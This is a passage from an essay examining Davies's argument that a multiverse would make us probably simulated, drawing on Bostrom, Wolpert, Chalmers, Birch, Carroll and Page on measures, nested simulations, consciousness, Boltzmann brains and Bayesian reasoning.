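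Choosing a universe at random does not help because, as Wolpert (2024) points out in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, no probability distribution can give every universe in an endless list the same chance. Equal chances would add up to either zero or infinity, rather than one. Saying that everything possible exists is not enough either. Ellis, Kirchner and Stoeger (2003) explain in *Multiverses and physical cosmology* that this description fits many different multiverses, and that calculating probabilities requires a measure on the universes that actually exist.

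Bostrom proposes a measure he calls limit density. It is the value that the fraction of observations of a given kind inside a sphere approaches as the sphere, centred on any point in spacetime, grows without limit. The measure locates simulated observers at the computer in base reality that ultimately runs them. This keeps simulations together with the civilisations that run them, so in an infinite space with the same laws and similar contents everywhere, the simulated fraction is again fN/(fN + 1).

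The proposal is harder to apply to the multiverses Davies has in mind. The separate universes of Level IV share no space, so no sphere around one could reach another. In eternal inflation, new bubbles form so quickly that most of them always lie near the edge of the region counted so far, so the answer depends on how one draws the edge.

For example, one could count everything that has happened before a cutoff time, then move the cutoff later. Young bubbles would always vastly outnumber older ones, so new civilisations would vastly outnumber those old enough to have built simulators. Almost nobody would be simulated, even if every civilisation eventually ran a million simulations. Cosmologists have good reason to reject this rule because it also implies that we should find ourselves in a much younger universe than we do. Carroll mentions this problem, known as the "youngness paradox".

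Multiverse theorists cannot escape Davies's argument by saying that the proportion of simulated observers is undefined, because they need a measure for their own predictions. Whatever measure they adopt to make predictions about dark energy will also apply to simulations. Neither Davies nor his opponents have shown whether it would put simulated observers in the majority.

### Simulations inside simulations

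Davies claims that simulated civilisations could run simulations of their own because any universal computer can imitate any other. But this requires enough memory and time. A simulated computer stores its data in the memory of the computer that runs it, and that computer must also carry out each of its operations. If a machine in base reality can support at most a thousand populations, that limit includes any populations nested inside others.

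Kipping calculates that if each civilisation divides its computing power among a thousand simulations, each simulated world has less than a thousandth of the original power, and each world simulated inside one of those has less than a millionth. At some level, the inhabitants have too little power to simulate conscious beings.

Carroll argues that most observers live at the lowest level of simulation, because each level contains many more worlds than the one above it. In Kipping's model, about 99 per cent of all worlds are at the lowest level if every civilisation that runs simulations runs a thousand and a tenth of simulated civilisations run their own. If we are typical, we should therefore be at the lowest level and unable to simulate conscious beings. But the argument assumes that simulating a civilisation is fairly easy, so Carroll concludes that one of its premises must be false.

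The conflict is less serious than it looks. Kipping replies that people at the lowest level could still make impressive simulations without conscious inhabitants, and so might reasonably suspect that better ones were possible. Bostrom accepts that most civilisations may never run simulations, because their simulators would stop them from using too much computing power. Davies needs only some civilisations elsewhere to be able to simulate conscious beings, so our inability to do so would not contradict him. But it would remove one of our main reasons for thinking that anyone can, since we judge what computers could do partly from our own computers.

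An endless series of simulations is logically possible. Wolpert proves that a universe could contain a computer that simulates the whole universe, including the computer itself. The universe would have to follow computable laws and contain a computer that can run any program and whose users can always add more memory. The proof relies on a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which guarantees that some programs can work with a complete description of themselves.

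The simulation must always lag behind the universe containing it. If the computer had finished calculating the state of the universe at noon by noon, its memory would have to hold a description of both itself and everything outside the computer, which would be too long to fit. Time in Wolpert's model advances in discrete steps, so a series of nested simulations, each lagging behind the one running it, can have only finitely many levels at any given moment.

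Wolpert's proof does little to support Davies's argument. It concerns logical possibility, and Wolpert notes that cosmology may prevent our universe from containing the required computer. The simulated people would also be exact copies of the people running the simulation, living under the same laws. Wolpert considers it meaningless to ask which are real, whereas the inhabitants of Davies's fake universes are wrong about the world they live in.

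### Whether simulated people would be conscious

Simulated populations count in the formula only if they are conscious. Page thinks the assumption that they are conscious is the weakest in the argument. He compares people who expect a copied computation to be conscious with the Pacific islanders who built airfields after the Second World War in the hope that cargo planes would return. The islanders had reproduced what they could see without knowing what made the planes come.

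The neuroscientist Christof Koch makes a similar point in the Nautilus article *Virtual Reality Poses the Same Riddles as the Cosmic Multiverse* (2017), noting that a computer can simulate a black hole without bending the space around the computer. Under integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical causal powers, so a computer simulation of a brain would not be conscious even if it reproduced everything the brain says. *Universe creation on a computer* goes further and argues that nobody could live inside a digital simulation, because simulating a physical system does not bring that system into existence.

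None of these arguments is decisive, since there is no accepted theory of what makes a system conscious. In his 2007 version, Davies avoids them by allowing simulators to use whatever physical process produces observers. But if that process requires something like a real brain for every inhabitant, fake universes take more resources to create, and Davies has less reason to expect them to outnumber real ones.

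## From a simulated world to the rejection of the multiverse

Even if Davies is right that a multiverse would make us probably simulated, he still has to show that this counts against the multiverse. There is no contradiction in a world where many universes exist and we live in a simulation, so he needs a reason to think that we are not simulated, or that nobody could reasonably believe in both.

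### Accepting the conclusion

Rees reached the same conclusion in 2003. He later told Kuhn that the idea was "a bit flaky" but fascinating, and that the real question was how powerful computers could become. The artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky told Kuhn it would be nice to know that we are part of a larger reality. Bostrom advises people who may be simulated to live much as they otherwise would, which includes brushing their teeth and being kind to others.

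The philosopher David Chalmers defends this attitude more fully in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (2024), where he argues that a simulated world is a real world. If we are in a detailed simulation, tables still exist, though we may be wrong about what they are ultimately made of. Most of our everyday beliefs are still true, and life can be roughly as good as in an unsimulated world. On this view, Davies's phrase "fake universe" is misleading.

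This defence works best for large simulations. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a simulation that contains only one city. People who leave the city stop existing, then reappear with false memories of their travels, and all news from elsewhere is invented. Davies expects fake universes to be common because they take few resources to make, and small ones would take the fewest.

Chalmers replies that something has to produce our detailed memories of distant friends, and the obvious way is to simulate the friends. He adds that large simulations contain far more people. If there were a million one-person simulations for every simulation of a billion people, a thousand times as many people would still live in the large ones. Even so, he allows at least a one in ten chance that, if we are simulated, our simulation is small.

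### Simulators as creators

In *Living in a Simulated Universe*, a chapter in the same 2007 collection as Davies's, Barrow agrees that simulators would bring the gods back "in unlimited numbers". The simulators could choose and change the laws of their worlds, work miracles or switch everything off. Barrow reports Davies's reductio without endorsing or disputing it.

Bostrom replies that simulators would be natural beings, subject to the laws of their own world. They would not be strictly all-knowing or all-powerful, and they might be finite. Their existence would leave open whether there is also a God, who might have created them. Given how much suffering our world contains, Chalmers suspects that if someone created it, that creator is morally imperfect at best.

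Simulators would be creators, which is awkward for anyone who adopted the multiverse to avoid having one. This doesn't make the multiverse less likely to exist, but it may make it less useful as an explanation. Barrow points out that simulators could engineer fine-tuning. If they chose our constants, their choice explains why those constants suit life, and we no longer need a multiverse to do so.

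We would still have to explain the simulators. Vaas (2010) observes in *Multiverse Scenarios in Cosmology* that a designer and a multiverse are compatible explanations of fine-tuning, and that a designer needs a cause too. If the physics of base reality resembles ours, its constants must also lie in narrow ranges for the simulators to exist, and a multiverse could explain why they do. If its physics is quite different, life there might not require fine-tuning. Simulators could therefore replace the multiverse as the explanation of our constants, but we can't tell whether we would need a multiverse to explain the constants of base reality.

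### Science inside a simulation

Davies fears that science would be pointless in a simulation. If simulators work as Barrow describes, scientists might instead have something new to discover.

Barrow notes that Disney animates light on a lake using rules of thumb that look right rather than the full laws of optics. Simulators would be tempted to take similar shortcuts. They might also have an incomplete knowledge of physics, so that small errors would build up until they had to correct them. The inhabitants would see slow drifts in the constants of nature and occasional sudden breaks in its laws.

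In the published version of the chapter, Barrow mentions "tantalizing" evidence that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, may have changed by a few parts in a million over the age of the universe. But he also explains that if space has extra dimensions, as string theory suggests, a change in their size would alter the constants we measure. Even a confirmed change in the constant would therefore not show that we are simulated.

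Simulators might also foresee our tests and adjust the world in advance. Barrow doubts that they could do this indefinitely, and compares the problem to forecasting an election. A published forecast can change how people vote, so no forecaster can guarantee that it will account for its own effects. But Barrow accepts that an unpublished forecast could be perfectly accurate. Simulators need not tell us their forecasts, so the comparison gives us little reason to expect them to fail.

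If the simulation runs on stable laws, science can discover them. Chalmers argues that these "fake" laws are the true laws of the world the simulation's inhabitants live in. The inhabitants would be mistaken only if they took these laws to be those of the world outside the simulation. Science would still be worth doing, though we might learn nothing from it about that outside world.

### Whether belief in the multiverse undermines itself

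Davies's objection about fake physics builds on this limitation:

1. Our observations support certain physical theories, such as inflation and quantum mechanics.
2. When extended to regions we can't observe, those theories suggest a multiverse.
3. If there is a multiverse, we are probably simulated.
4. If we are simulated, the physics we observe may not hold in base reality.
5. So anyone who believes in a multiverse because of steps 1 and 2 loses that reason for believing in it.

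This is like reading in an encyclopedia that most of its entries are invented. We would have reason to distrust every entry, including that one, but we wouldn't have learned that any particular entry was false. Similarly, a multiverse could exist even if our physics gave us no reason to believe in one.

Chalmers's view doesn't restore the lost evidence either. If our theories describe only the simulated world, we can't use them to learn whether other universes exist outside it. The distant regions these theories describe may not exist even inside the simulation, since the simulators don't need to compute places that nobody can visit or observe.

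Step 4 is also less secure than it looks. People who run ancestor-simulations have good reason to copy their own physics. If they do, simulated physicists would be right about the outside world, and their evidence for a multiverse would be sound. Davies's argument needs simulators whose own physics differs from the physics they simulate, and they have less obvious reason to make a world like ours.

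The objection also has little force against Tegmark's Level IV, which is Davies's main target. Tegmark's case for Level IV doesn't depend on which laws we observe, so it would be no stronger or weaker inside a simulation. The objection is more damaging to eternal inflation, which is based on the physics we observe, but Davies is prepared to accept some multiverse of that kind. Vaas briefly mentions Davies's slippery slope and suggests that some restriction on what exists would be needed to avoid universes with magic or simulations of every fantasy.

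### Bostrom's reply to a similar objection

Bostrom's own argument faces a similar objection. He uses our physics to estimate what advanced computers could do, but if we are simulated, our physics may be misleading. He answers that if we are simulated, then the third of his three alternatives, that almost all people like us are simulated, is true. If we are not, our evidence about computers is reliable and the original argument works. Either way, at least one of the three alternatives is true.

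The same reasoning shows only that either we are simulated or there is probably a multiverse, which is not enough to defend the multiverse hypothesis. If we are not simulated, our physics is reliable and supports a multiverse. If we are simulated, we know only that base reality contains at least one simulation, and a single universe could contain one.

It might still rescue the claim that we are probably simulated. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone with our evidence holds two views:

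- If we are unsimulated, there is a 90 per cent chance of a multiverse.
- If there is a multiverse, there is a 1 per cent chance that we are unsimulated.

We can calculate the probability that we are unsimulated and in a multiverse in two ways, which must agree:

0.9 × P(unsimulated) = 0.01 × P(multiverse).

Since P(multiverse) can't exceed 1, P(unsimulated) can't exceed about 0.011. This person must be at least about 98.9 per cent confident of being simulated, but could give the multiverse almost any probability.

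The philosopher Jonathan Birch would question the 1 per cent figure. In *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, Birch (2012) accuses Bostrom of trusting our evidence about computers while distrusting our evidence about our own bodies. Bostrom needs the evidence about computers to show that there could be many simulated people. He needs to set aside the evidence about our bodies because, if we had good evidence of having physical hands, we would have no reason to judge whether we are simulated by the proportion of people who are. Yet our evidence about our hands seems at least as good as our evidence about the limits of computing.

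Birch also rejects the two-possibilities reply. He imagines being told that 60 per cent of people carry a certain stretch of DNA that has no visible effect. Normally, he should be 60 per cent confident of carrying it. But suppose that only non-carriers are reliably told the true percentage. If he is a carrier, the real figure could be anything, so he can't adopt 60 per cent as his probability of being one. We would be in the same position if only unsimulated people had reliable evidence about how many people are simulated.

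One could answer that the real computers must be at least as powerful as the ones we see, because a machine must be at least as powerful as any it simulates. Birch replies that simulators could make one person falsely believe that powerful computers exist, without simulating those computers. A simulated person could be confident only that at least one civilisation can run at least one simulation.

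This matters for the calculation above because the 1 per cent must refer to people with our evidence, and most of them could be unsimulated even if most observers are simulated. Davies therefore has to show that many simulations would reproduce the evidence that led us to infer a multiverse.

### The comparison with Boltzmann brains

Cosmologists already reject some theories as self-undermining. Dark energy may give empty space a tiny but permanent temperature. If so, random fluctuations could occasionally assemble a conscious brain with false memories. Such observers are called Boltzmann brains, after Boltzmann's idea that our surroundings are a chance fluctuation. Page estimates that the expected number in any given region is around one divided by e to the power of 10⁶⁹. But in a universe that lasts forever, they could still vastly outnumber ordinary observers.

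Carroll (2017) argues in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* that we can't rule out being random fluctuations just because we have bodies. Fluctuations would produce both floating brains and people with arms, offices and telescopes that seem to detect the afterglow of the Big Bang. Such people would be much rarer than bare brains, but in a universe dominated by fluctuations they would still outnumber ordinary observers with the same evidence. Checking the telescope again wouldn't help, because most people who remember having just checked would also be fluctuations.

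Carroll calls such theories "cognitively unstable". If we are fluctuations, our knowledge of physics arose by chance, including the physics that led us to think we are fluctuations, so we can't believe the theory and also have good reason to. Carroll accepts that this doesn't prove the theory false, but he recommends giving it a prior probability of zero or close to it, because otherwise we couldn't justify being confident of anything. He also recommends rejecting the whole cosmological model rather than keeping it and assuming that we are among its few ordinary observers.

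Davies similarly rejects a multiverse because of what it implies about its typical observers. Bostrom accepts this form of reasoning for Boltzmann brains. In *The Simulation Argument*, his online guide to the debate, he discusses a paper which argues that Boltzmann brains would outnumber simulated people and that something must therefore be wrong with this way of reasoning. Bostrom suggests that the cosmological theories that predict so many Boltzmann brains may be at fault instead.

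But the two cases differ in how much of our knowledge we would lose. A Boltzmann brain has no reason to trust its memories or reasoning, whereas a simulated person can have accurate memories of a stable world. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith disputes this, arguing that anyone who seriously suspects they are simulated must also suspect that their memories are invented. Chalmers replies that in a typical simulation, reasoning and most beliefs are still reliable. If he is right, Davies can't use Carroll's justification for a near-zero prior, because we could still know a great deal in a multiverse where we were simulated.

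Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that these theories are cognitively unstable but thinks ordinary probability is enough to reject them. As he explained in 2007, most Boltzmann brains would have disordered experiences, so our orderly experiences are strong evidence against any theory in which Boltzmann brains dominate. This approach is less useful against simulations, because a well-made simulation would be as orderly as a real world. Our orderly experience would still count against our being simulated if most simulated worlds were as chaotic as Page once suggested.

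The Boltzmann brain problem remains unsettled. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) debate a radical solution in which observers do not fundamentally exist inside a physical world. Under this solution, what someone should expect next would depend on the pattern of their present state rather than on how many copies of them exist.

### What would count against the multiverse

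The self-undermining objection could at most remove our evidence for a multiverse. To give evidence against one, Davies would have to show that we are not simulated, and then argue that we probably would be if there were a multiverse.

The strength of that argument depends on how likely it is that we would be unsimulated if there were no multiverse. As an illustration, suppose we first give the multiverse a probability of 50 per cent and then learn for certain that we are unsimulated.

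| Chance of being unsimulated if there is a multiverse | Chance of being unsimulated if there is no multiverse | Probability of a multiverse after learning that we are unsimulated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | About 2 per cent |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 50 per cent |

By Bayes' theorem, the first result is (0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.02. In the second row, being unsimulated is equally likely with or without a multiverse, so it isn't evidence for or against one. Adding universes doesn't in itself raise the proportion of simulated people, so Davies can't simply assume the probabilities in the first row.

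We also have no obvious way to learn that we are unsimulated. Bostrom points out that simulators could easily prove to us that we are simulated, for example by making a window appear with a message saying so. There is no equivalent proof that we are not. Some physicists have suggested looking for signs that space is a grid of points, which might affect the directions from which the most energetic cosmic rays arrive. But finding no such signs would rule out only a crude method of simulation, and simulators could fake the results.

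The absence of glitches is weaker evidence. Suppose half of all simulated worlds would have shown obvious glitches by now, while unsimulated worlds never do. Seeing none would then lower the probability of a multiverse from 50 per cent to about 40 per cent with the chances in the first row of the table, and leave it at 50 per cent with those in the second.

Birch considers the view that we have evidence that we are unsimulated, such as our knowledge that we have physical hands. If this evidence made it very unlikely that we are simulated, then, given the first row of the table, we could all but rule out a multiverse by looking at our hands. Carroll describes a similar case from Hartle and Srednicki. Suppose there is an even chance that a trillion intelligent beings live on Jupiter. If we reason as though we were picked at random from all intelligent beings in the solar system, being human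 reduces that chance to less than 1 per cent, even though nobody has looked at Jupiter. Multiverse theorists who rely on the typicality assumption can't simply dismiss this kind of inference, but it is a weak basis for rejecting a cosmological theory.

A general discovery about simulations would not help Davies either. If we learned that almost every civilisation destroys itself before it can run simulations, we could be confident that we are unsimulated, but so could almost everyone else, whether or not there is a multiverse. Similarly, if Page is right that simulated people would not be conscious, every conscious observer in a multiverse would be unsimulated. In either case, the fact that we are unsimulated would be no evidence against a multiverse.
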